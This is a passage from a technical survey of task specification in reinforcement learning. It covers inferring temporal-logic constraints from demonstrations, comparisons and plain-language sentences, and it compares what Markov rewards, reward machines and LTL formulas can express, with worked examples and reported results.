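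Brozovich and colleagues prove that these features can replace the automaton's state, provided that different automaton states always have different chances of success. That condition may not hold if, for example, Joe has to collect a key and a coin, in either order, from opposite ends of a symmetrical room. When he is in the middle with one of them, his chance of success could be the same whichever he has, but the direction he needs to go depends on which one it is.

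In practice, the features contained nearly all the necessary information. In two tasks with a four-legged robot, a simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from them with more than 99% accuracy. One task required the robot to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it had passed a fourth, and avoid both a fifth and a moving second robot. Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, which both have access to the automaton. The results for CyclER and LCER varied widely between runs, which makes Actor-Predictor's lead over CyclER less certain. Actor-Predictor learned most slowly because it receives no reward until it satisfies the whole specification.

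Actor-Predictor's clearest advantage was on a task that no finite automaton can represent. The agent had to complete one errand n times and then a second errand exactly n times, with a higher reward for a larger n. An automaton would need more states for each increase in n, and even one limited to n = 15 had 137 states. CyclER used this automaton and reached n = 2. Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and stayed at n = 1 in the fifth.

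Someone still has to provide a program that checks each finished run against the specification, because the predictor learns from the results. The expert also loses the reward machine's table of states, where anyone can look up whether Joe counts as having the key and what reward he will get next. Actor-Predictor spreads that information across the features of a neural network, and the researchers needed the true automaton states to train the classifier that recovered it.

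## The case for inferring constraints from experts

A compiler can turn a formula into a reward, but the expert still has to write the formula. Many people who do a task well can't state its rules, but they can demonstrate it, pick the better of two attempts, or say in a plain sentence what to avoid. Researchers can use these demonstrations, choices and sentences as data from which a program infers the underlying constraint. Unlike a learned reward, the inferred constraint should be readable and correctable by a person.

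Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, compare teaching a robot by demonstration to showing a friend a video game. The friend understands what counts as completing a mission long before they can play it competently. A robot that first learned what counts as completing its task could then look for acceptable ways of doing it that the expert never showed.

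### Why demonstrations fit too many formulas

Suppose a robot has to lay a place setting with a plate, a bowl that stands on the plate, and a fork. The expert demonstrates it three times:

1. plate, bowl, fork
2. plate, fork, bowl
3. plate, bowl, fork

The expert's actual rule is that all three objects end up on the table and the plate goes down before the bowl. The fork can go down at any time. But all three demonstrations satisfy each of these formulas:

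| Formula | Symbols | Possible runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| *true* (the empty formula) | 1 | 16 |
| ◇plate ∧ ◇bowl ∧ ◇fork | 8 | 6 |
| the same, and ¬bowl U plate | 13 | 3 |
| the same, and ¬fork U plate | 18 | 2 |

The last column assumes the robot places each object at most once and can stop at any time, which gives 16 possible runs, including doing nothing. The third formula is the expert's. The fourth also requires the plate to be placed before the fork, which happened by chance in all three demonstrations.

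Many other formulas also fit the demonstrations. A formula could require placing the plate, placing the bowl, placing the fork, placing the plate before the bowl, or placing the plate before the fork. Combining these five requirements in every way gives 20 rules with different meanings, and the demonstrations satisfy all of them. A hundred more demonstrations that start with the plate wouldn't rule out any of them. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) describes the same problem with a teacher who always places the dishes before the cutlery, since the order could be a social convention or a coincidence.

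### Searching for a formula by violation cost

The usual way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that such rewards can be hard for people to understand and correct, and can't represent complex goals about time. They search instead for a temporal logic formula, and judge each candidate by its length in symbols and by how much better it fits the demonstrations than it fits the behaviour of an agent that acts at random. An empty formula explains nothing by the second measure, because random behaviour satisfies it as well as the expert does.

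Since a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish one fall from many, Kasenberg and Scheutz use a violation cost, which measures how many steps someone would have to delete from a run to make the formula true of the rest:

Viol(τ) = the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the deleted steps t

If γ is 0.9 and Joe is falling only at step 3, the run's violation cost for the formula □¬fall is 0.9³, or 0.73. If he is still falling at step 4, the cost is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or 1.39. A formula's score is the total cost of the demonstrations minus the expected cost of the same number of random runs, so lower scores are better. Because a demonstration ends but the formula applies to an endless run, the program treats the expert's later actions as random.

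For the place setting, a simplified version could count each failed run as 1 and treat all 16 runs as equally likely for the random agent. The four formulas then score 0, −0.63, −0.81 and −0.88 per demonstration. Each formula is longer than the one before but has a better (lower) score, so none is both shorter and better-scoring than another. The method would keep all four, and Kasenberg and Scheutz let the designer decide how many extra symbols a better fit justifies.

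Tests of the idea used a genetic algorithm, which recombined and mutated a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations. The algorithm ran 20 times for each test and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

The first test had a good state and a bad one. The expert's goal was □good (always be in the good state), but trying to reach that state worked only 1% of the time. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, the expert tried at every step and reached the good state once. When the search scored formulas only on the states visited, "always false" tied with □good, and the search returned "always false" in 18 of 20 runs and □good in the other two. To capture what the expert was trying to do, Kasenberg and Scheutz then scored formulas on the average violation cost that the expert's chosen actions in each situation would lead to. This version found □good in all 20 runs.

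The second test was a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery. The demonstrator followed a formula about vacuuming until the room was clean, but the search always returned □roomClean and □◇roomClean. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these describe the behaviour better because they are simpler and produce identical trajectories. But the room started with five units of dirt and still had one when the demonstration ended, so it was never clean. Used as a strict test, □roomClean would reject the demonstrations it was inferred from, so it makes sense only as a goal to approach as closely as possible.

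The search also scales badly. The cleaning problem had only 77 states and five actions, but the version that uses actions took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a simple reward function could represent the goal in both tests, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster.

### Comparing the expert with an agent that wants the reward

A random agent is a weak comparison, because it fails most tests anyway. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, compare the expert with an agent that is trying to earn a known reward. Their method alternates between two steps:

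1. A genetic search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the agent's earlier runs violate.
2. The agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under that formula, and its new runs go into the next search.

A formula's basic score is the share of the agent's runs that violate it, or zero if any demonstration violates it. The search also subtracts a penalty for longer formulas. The empty formula scores zero because no run violates it.

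Inferring constraints from experts assumes that an expert who passes up a reward has a reason. Suppose the forks are within easy reach and the robot gets more reward for finishing quickly. The robot will start with the fork, which the expert never did, so the search will add the constraint "plate before fork". That constraint is justified if the expert was also in a hurry, but not if the expert didn't care about speed.

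Cho and colleagues report that their method had fewer constraint violations than competing methods on four simulated tasks, with rewards close to the expert's. They also transferred a learned constraint to a real robot inserting a peg into a shallow hole: once the peg touches the corner at more than a certain angle, it must keep touching it until the end. The program learned the angle too, because it builds its own propositions by setting thresholds on the numbers in the state.

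### A probability for every formula

Shah, Kamath and colleagues don't try to settle on one formula. They assign a probability to each candidate and let the learner stay unsure. To keep the number of candidates manageable, they build formulas from three templates:

- □τ for conditions that must always hold, such as avoiding collisions
- π → ◇ω for subtasks the agent must complete if some condition π holds at the start, such as placing a dessert spoon if the menu includes dessert
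- π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) for pairs of subtasks with a required order

Learning then means working out which conditions, subtasks and pairs belong in the formula. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula φ given the demonstrations D is proportional to

P(φ) × P(D | φ)

The first factor is how plausible the formula was beforehand, and the second is how likely an expert following it would be to produce these demonstrations.

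Shah and colleagues took their inspiration from Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 work on concept learning, which offers a way to break the tie. If the expert picks at random from all the runs a rule allows, a stricter rule makes each of them more likely. Under the expert's true rule, each demonstration has a probability of 1/3, so three have a probability of 1/27. Under the empty formula it is 1/16³, or 1/4,096. If the four formulas start out equally plausible, the results are:

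| Formula | After the three demonstrations | After a fourth: fork, plate, bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All three objects | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Plate before bowl | 22.2% | 94.0% |
| Plate before bowl and fork | 74.9% | 0% |

This calculation almost eliminates the empty formula, but it also favours the rule that is too strict. One demonstration that starts with the fork corrects the mistake. The 2023 method can also learn from runs that the expert labels unacceptable. Rejecting "bowl, plate, fork" would rule out the first two formulas.

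Shah, Kamath and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications in a synthetic task and a real table-setting task. They also inferred mission objectives for combat flying exercises with many friendly and hostile aircraft, and the model's outputs agreed well with the judgments of an expert acting as commander.

### Planning without knowing which formula is right

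A robot still has to act while several formulas remain possible. PUnS offers four ways to define success:

- **Most likely:** satisfy the single most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** add each satisfied formula's probability, subtract each violated formula's, and maximise the total.
- **Chance-constrained:** keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, then apply the minimum-regret score to those.

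After the first three demonstrations, placing the plate first satisfies all four place-setting formulas and has a minimum-regret score of 1. Starting with the fork and then placing the plate and bowl violates only the strictest formula, but it scores −0.50 because that formula is highly probable. The robot therefore follows a rule that may not exist, which makes its behavior slightly less varied without violating any of the formulas.

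The choice of definition matters more when formulas conflict. In one example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a location that a third, with a probability of 0.8, requires the agent to visit. Maximum coverage favours satisfying the first two formulas, while minimum regret favours satisfying the third, which scores 0.6 compared with −0.6 for the other two.

To train the agent, a program applies progression to all the formulas at once, and each resulting combination of remaining formulas becomes a state of a reward machine. Overlap between the formulas rules out some combinations, which keeps the machine smaller. In one example with two formulas, only 5 of the 12 combinations could occur.

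Shah and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had to place eight objects, three of which formed a stack, so 6,720 orders were acceptable. They deliberately used the formulas inferred from 30 demonstrations, because this set left the most uncertainty. It contained 25 candidates, and the true formula was only the fourth most probable. They then ran each trained policy 20 times on the robot and 20,000 times in simulation:

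| Definition of success | Formulas used | Machine states | Robot runs with a violation | Simulated runs with a violation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Using only the most probable formula led to violations in half of the simulated runs, because that formula lacked one of the required orders. This is strong evidence for keeping more than one formula, at least with so few demonstrations. Keeping just four formulas was nearly as safe as keeping all 25, needed a much smaller machine, and let the robot use more than twice as many orders.

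### Learning an automaton from comparisons

An expert who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. A reward learned from such comparisons gives every trajectory a number, so any two trajectories are either ranked or tied. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) also allows the answer "these can't be compared".

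In one example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most prefers that it start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other type. The worst outcome is that it pollinates nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. The supervisor can't rank the two outcomes in between against each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types, starting with daisies or orchids.

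The learner doesn't know these categories. It gets pairs of event sequences, each with the answer "better", "equally good" or "not comparable", and produces an automaton whose states have ranks:

1. Put sequences in the same group if the supervisor called them equally good, directly or through a chain of other sequences.
2. Order the groups using the "better" answers. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
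3. Build a tree with one state for every beginning of a sequence in the data.
4. Go through the states in a fixed order and try to merge each with an earlier one. Reject a merge if it would force two sequences with different ranks into the same state.

The last step must account for what could happen next as well as the current rank. "Nothing yet" and "daisies" are both in the worst category, but if the bee now pollinates tulips, they become "only tulips" and "daisies, then tulips", which are in different categories. The automaton therefore needs separate states for "nothing yet" and "daisies".

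Deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete, so an efficient method for arbitrary data is unlikely to exist. Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm still finds the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time if the sequences cover every state and transition, at least one comparison separates each pair of different states, and the answers together determine the whole order.

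They generated random sequences and took the answers from the true automaton, with ten sets of data for each size. The table shows how many of the ten gave the correct result:

| Sequences | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Computation took under a minute even for the largest sets, but comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others requires roughly 10,000 comparisons or more, far too many for one supervisor. The simulated supervisor also never made a mistake or contradicted itself. A practical version would have to select comparisons carefully and tolerate wrong answers.

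### Learning weights while safety stays fixed

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) rely much less on people's comparisons of runs. An expert writes the formula, and the program uses the comparisons only to learn how important each part of it is. Karagulle and colleagues are concerned that people may prefer an unsafe run because they can't recognise the danger, and that a reward learned from that choice would favour the unsafe behaviour.

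Signal temporal logic can express these constraints as formulas whose propositions are inequalities about measured quantities. Each run has a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. "And" and "always" take the smallest value among their parts or time steps, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. The weighted version multiplies each part's value by a positive number before taking the smallest or largest.

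Suppose a robot must stay clear of an obstacle and end up inside a target area. The first two columns of numbers give its margins in metres:

| Run | Distance from obstacle | Depth inside target | Robustness, equal weights | Robustness, target weighted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −0.1 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With equal weights, run B ranks first. If the expert prefers A, the program can raise the weight on the target. But run C hits the obstacle, and a negative number stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight. So C ranks below A and B however often the expert prefers it.

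The program searches for the weights that put the most pairs in the expert's order. This is hard because the unknown weights multiply each other in nested formulas. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, but negative numbers have no logarithm, so Karagulle and colleagues first delete every part whose sign differs from the whole run's. This is safe because such a part can't determine the result. If the remaining numbers are all negative, the program uses their absolute values and swaps "smallest" and "largest". The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that solvers can solve to a provably best answer given enough time.

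In a simulated navigation task, the robot had to visit one of two areas and then a third while avoiding an unsafe square. Karagulle and colleagues used answers about five pairs of trajectories to choose its route. Reversing one answer changed the route, and reversing all five produced a third route.

They also learned weights for a formula that ranks Formula 1 drivers at Monza, using the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races, and tested it on the 2025 race. The formula had five parts: finishing the race, grid position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The learned weights ordered 85.0% of pairs correctly when cars that didn't start or finish were excluded, and 81.1% when they were included. Choosing the best of 1,000 random sets of weights gave averages of 84.8% and 76.6%. The 0.2-point gain is negligible, and the 4.5-point gain is well within the random method's standard deviation of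 9.7 points. The solver also started from the best of 10,000 random sets, and it had a four-hour limit, so its answer may not have been optimal.

The weights are easy to read. Grid position mattered most when the data excluded cars that failed to start or finish, and lap times mattered most when it included them. The safety guarantee is mathematical and doesn't depend on these experiments, but it covers only dangers written into the formula.

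### Learning to interpret constraints in plain sentences

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, let people write the constraint in ordinary English. Instead of translating the sentence into LTL, they train a neural network to mark what it forbids. Their benchmark, HazardWorld, has three types of constraint:

- **Budgetary** constraints limit how often the agent may enter certain places. One sentence allows walking on lava up to five times, thanks to special shoes.
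- **Relational** constraints set a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps from water.
- **Sequential** constraints take effect after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

The last example would be □(grass → □¬water) in LTL. All three types only prohibit behavior, and a separate reward defines the agent's task.

In the grid version, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key, and sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it. A constraint interpreter takes the sentence and this view as input and outputs a mask of the forbidden squares and the number of times the agent may enter them. For sequential constraints, it also has a memory of where the agent has been, which serves the same function as an automaton's state. A second network chooses actions using the view, the mask and a running count of violations.

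The interpreter is trained first, on a random agent's runs labelled with the correct masks and limits. The second network then learns to earn rewards. Each update first improves the reward, then moves the policy back towards those that keep the expected number of violations within the limit. Yang and colleagues prefer this to subtracting a large penalty for each violation, which can make training unstable or teach the agent not to move at all.

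Crowd workers wrote 984 constraints for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Testing used a held-out fifth of the sentences and different rewards. In the grid, the reward for the key changed from +3 to −3. The interpreter received no further training. Across the two settings, the agents earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. A single network that received the sentence and the view together usually failed to transfer what it had learned about constraints to the new task. The separate interpreter could also handle several constraints at once by adding their masks, although it had trained on only one at a time.

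The mask keeps some advantages of written constraints. A person can see which squares the agent treats as forbidden, and the constraint stays the same when the task changes. But a neural network turns the sentence into the mask, and that step is as hard to inspect as a learned reward. The agent also limits violations only on average. The workers wrote their sentences to describe constraints that Yang and colleagues had already defined, so the correct masks were available for training. An expert with a new type of rule would need new training data.

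### What people still have to supply

Inferring a formula still requires propositions to build it from. Shah, Kamath and colleagues assume that the propositions and their detectors already exist. Cho and colleagues' program can set its own thresholds, but only for quantities that the state already records.

Like learned rewards, inferred formulas also have the weakness that they depend on the method's own assumptions wherever the data don't settle the question. These assumptions include the preference for strict rules in the place-setting example and the belief that experts want the reward. The advantage of a formula is that the expert can check it. Someone who reads "¬fork U plate" can say that the fork doesn't matter and delete that part, without collecting more demonstrations or retraining a reward model.

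## What constraints and rewards can each express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a number that the agent receives. If this is right, people could turn every instruction into a reward, and a formula would at most be a more readable way of writing that reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) tested the hypothesis for rewards that depend only on the current step.

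### Three kinds of task

They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who learns about it only through rewards. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, like the set Π_INST in the definitions of Sukai Huang and colleagues
- an ordering of policies, in which Alice might call some great, some good and some terrible, and leave others unranked
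- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or failing that, the subgoal in under twenty"

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has a higher expected discounted total reward from the start state than every policy outside it. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal totals. A reward expresses either of the two orderings if the totals follow Alice's order.

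Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three forms, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. Not every finite environment has such a task. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for every finite environment, which is too strong.

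### Two rooms and two signals

The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. Suppose a robot is in either a left or a right room. At each step it rings a bell or flashes a light, then moves to the other room whichever it did. The expert wants a different signal in each room so that people can tell where the robot is, but doesn't mind which room gets which.

Let the rewards for the bell and the light be p and q in the left room, and r and s in the right room. The robot starts on the left. Its discounted total is then the entry below divided by 1 − γ²:

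| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Total × (1 − γ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bell | light | yes | p + γs |
| light | bell | yes | q + γr |
| bell | bell | no | p + γr |
| light | light | no | q + γs |

The two acceptable rows add up to p + q + γ(r + s), and so do the two unacceptable rows. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat both unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are. If Alice gives a reward of 1 for the bell on the left and 1 for the light on the right, with γ at 0.9, the totals are 10, 0, 5.3 and 4.7, which puts one acceptable policy first and the other last. The same argument applies to two-step trajectories, so it covers all three forms of task.

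In LTL the instruction is short:

□((bell → ○light) ∧ (light → ○bell))

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula without the □. That version checks only the first two signals, which is enough for a robot that always does the same thing in the same room.

The example also shows a limit on what a reward model can learn from comparisons. Suppose people compare each acceptable run with each unacceptable one equally often and always choose correctly. Because the sums are equal, any reward that makes one choice more likely makes another less likely by at least as much. The best fit assigns all four runs the same total and gives every choice a probability of 50%. More comparisons don't help if the model scores each step separately.

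Abel and colleagues state that the reward still fails if we change the discount factor or let the signal affect where the robot goes next. An argument from their appendix explains why. If we improve an acceptable policy one state at a time until it is the best possible, its value never falls, so every policy along the way must also be acceptable. A chain of one-state changes must therefore connect all the acceptable policies without leaving the set. But the robot's two acceptable policies differ in both rooms, and changing the action in only one room always gives an unacceptable policy.

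Their paper also contains a less interesting kind of counterexample, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never visits. Neither a reward nor a formula can separate these policies, because their trajectories are identical.

One example mixes the two kinds. The task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, and the acceptable policies are "always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right". If the agent never slips and always starts in the same cell, the only obstacle is what these policies do in cells they never reach. Rewarding "up" in the cells above the start, "right" in the cells to its right, and so on, makes straight runs optimal. If the agent can slip sideways, it can reach the same cell while going in different directions, so the reward must depend on the agent's history.

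### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

1. List the neighbours of each acceptable policy, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from it in exactly one state.
2. For every policy on either list, calculate ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a) × R(s, a), which is linear in the unknown rewards R.
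3. Use linear programming to find rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat all the neighbours by the largest possible margin.
4. If the margin is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, no reward expresses the task.

Checking the neighbours is enough because any chain of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the best one must pass through a neighbour. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in one state.

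The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the input includes Alice's whole list of acceptable policies. An environment with 10 states and 8 actions has over a billion policies, so the list can be enormous even when an equivalent formula fits on one line. The rewards must also be allowed to take any value. If Alice can choose only from a fixed, finite set of values, the policy-ordering version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

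One variant is to find a single reward that works in several environments. Sometimes no such reward exists, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. This supports Littman and colleagues' argument that designers have to fit a reward to its environment, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. Allowing acceptable policies to have unequal values made more sets expressible, and sets of very different policies were the hardest to express.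 These experiments show that inexpressible tasks are not limited to specially constructed counterexamples. But experts don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the results are weak evidence of what share of real instructions a Markov reward would miss.

A second experiment used a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, in which an agent near the fire never moves towards it and relies on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, an agent with the algorithm's reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent ended up behaving slightly differently. The comparison favours the algorithm because it was given the two policies as input.

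### What a single formula cannot rank

Rewards can also express some rankings that a single formula can't. Subramani and colleagues use an environment with one state and three actions, A, B and C, and three policies that each repeat one action forever. The expert prefers A to B and B to C. Each policy produces one trajectory, and a formula is either true or false of it. To rank A above B, the formula must be true for A and false for B, so it can't rank C below B. Rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C produce the right order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a single formula likewise can't rank taking the ladder above jumping off the cliff and also rank the jump above hitting the skull.

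Chance gives a formula more ranks, because it can be true with any probability from 0 to 1. It still treats all failures alike. Consider two policies for "reach the door and never fall":

| Policy | Reaches the door safely | Runs out of time | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The bold policy satisfies the formula more often, so it ranks higher. An expert who thinks a fall is much worse than a timeout would choose the careful one. If we ignore discounting, a reward of 1 for reaching the door and a penalty for falling will rank the careful policy higher once the penalty exceeds 1. An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying the whole formula may therefore accept a greater risk of breaking a "never" clause if this makes it more likely to satisfy the formula overall.

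### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and determined, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether one can express everything the other can. They require an objective to rank all policies correctly, including those that choose actions at random, which is stricter than requiring it to identify a set of acceptable policies. They argue that the full ranking matters because training often stops short of the best policy.

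Four tasks are enough to separate LTL, Markov rewards, reward machines and average reward per step:

| Task | LTL | Markov reward | Reward machine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use different signals in the two rooms | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rank three policies in a deterministic environment | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Never leave the start, with all other policies equally bad | yes | no | no | yes |
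| Prefer one of two routes that end in the same place | yes | yes | yes | no |

Average reward fails on the last task because events that happen only once don't affect it. If Joe ends up in the same place after the ladder as after the cliff, the long-run average is the same.

The third task resembles Littman and colleagues' "stay in the good state forever", where any chance of leaving, however small, gives the formula a probability of zero. Here the agent can leave the start for a place from which it never returns. A discounted reward of 1 for each step at the start, with γ at 0.99, gives these values:

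| Chance of leaving per step | Probability that the formula is true | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a reward machine's memory doesn't change this, since a tiny change in the policy changes the discounted total reward only slightly. The reward still ranks the policy that never leaves first, and it fails the test only because it doesn't treat all the other policies as equally bad. Distinguishing among them seems like an advantage in practice, since a policy that hardly ever leaves is much better than one that leaves immediately.

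None of the four methods can express "take route A at least half the time, and beyond that I don't care". Suppose each trajectory has a score, and a policy's value is its expected score. The expert prefers always taking route A to always taking route B, so A must have the higher score. But she is indifferent between always taking A and choosing between A and B by a coin toss, which is possible only if the scores are equal. The expert therefore has to state a required probability of success separately from the formula or reward.

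Some of the 17 formalisms can express far more, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize the most expressive ones in general. Abel and Ho likewise point out that Markov rewards are popular largely because they are computationally convenient, since standard planning and learning algorithms are built around them.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from an expert's preferences between lotteries over finite histories, where a lottery gives each history a probability. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

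1. Completeness: the expert can compare any two lotteries, though she may find them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
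5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. They already guarantee a reward of a sort. If u is the utility of a history, the agent can receive the increase in u after every step. But working out that increase may require remembering everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it makes utility follow the rule

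u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is the history after it. Bowling and colleagues have also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The discount can vary from step to step, which gives these rewards more freedom than those with a single fixed γ.

The expert's preferences for the robot with two signals break the fifth axiom. She prefers a light on the right after a bell on the left, but a bell on the right after a light on the left. The axiom allows a shared first step to weaken or erase a preference, but here the first step reverses it.

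A single formula doesn't conflict with the first four axioms over finite runs, since "true" and "false" can serve as utilities of 1 and 0. In this setting, a formula therefore adds only memory to a Markov reward. Other ways of specifying tasks do break these four axioms. For example, the preferences of the pollinating robot bee's supervisor violate completeness because the supervisor couldn't compare certain outcomes.

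Limits on *average* violations, like those in HazardWorld, can break independence. Suppose a delivery robot may have at most one collision per trip on average. Plan A earns 2 with no collisions, and plan B earns 10 with two. The expert must choose A, because B is over the limit. If a coin toss before each trip now cancels it on tails, plan B averages one collision and earns 5 on average, while plan A earns 1, so the expert should switch to B. No reward, with or without memory, can represent this reversal.

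### Adding memory

A reward machine solves the two-room problem using three states: no signal yet, last signal a bell, and last signal a light. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the signal changes. With γ at 0.9, both acceptable policies have a discounted return of 9 and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0.

Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the expert cares enough about a predictable total, the agent should remember the number it received and choose the other one, so that the total is always 1. Abel and Ho describe related work from 2025 in which the agent tracks its total so far, so that it can follow instructions to keep the total within a range.

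A machine with finitely many states still can't count without limit, so no finite automaton could represent Actor-Predictor's task of repeating two errands equally often. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines with a language that can count and handle conditions with parameters. LTL can't count without limit either, and in one respect it is even weaker than finite machines. Pierre Wolper showed in the early 1980s that it can't express "ring the bell at every second step, and do what you like in between", which a machine can express with only a few states.

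*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses a different limit, which is that ordinary reward machines can only output fixed rewards, not noisy ones. This matters when a program has to infer the machine from observed rewards. It doesn't affect how policies rank by expected reward, because replacing each noisy reward with its average leaves the expected totals unchanged.

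### Adding dimensions

Another option is to give the agent several rewards at once and set a minimum for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that two are enough for the two-state example. For the robot, the light earns 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second, and the bell earns 0 on both. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8. In other words, the discounted number of flashes must be between 2 and 8:

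| Left room | Right room | Discounted flashes | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bell | light | 4.7 | yes |
| light | bell | 5.3 | yes |
| bell | bell | 0 | no |
| light | light | 10 | no |

Miura proves that this approach works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy behaves identically to an acceptable one. It never needs more rewards than the number of unacceptable policies, which can be very large.

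The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that involve chance. If the robot tosses a fair coin in each room to choose its signal, its discounted number of flashes is 5, so it passes the test even though it repeats the previous signal half the time. Adding more rewards can't fix this. On average, the coin-tossing robot uses each signal in each room exactly as often as an equal mixture of the two acceptable policies, so it meets any set of minimums that both of them meet. The LTL formula rejects it because the robot is certain to repeat a signal over an endless run.

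### Ranking several formulas

The opposite problem, that a formula doesn't rank trajectories, is easier to fix. An expert can assign a reward of 2 for satisfying one formula and 1 for satisfying another, which is enough to rank A above B and B above C. The planning languages with ranked preferences and the weighted formulas in earlier sections work similarly. The result is again a reward, but it depends on the whole trajectory.

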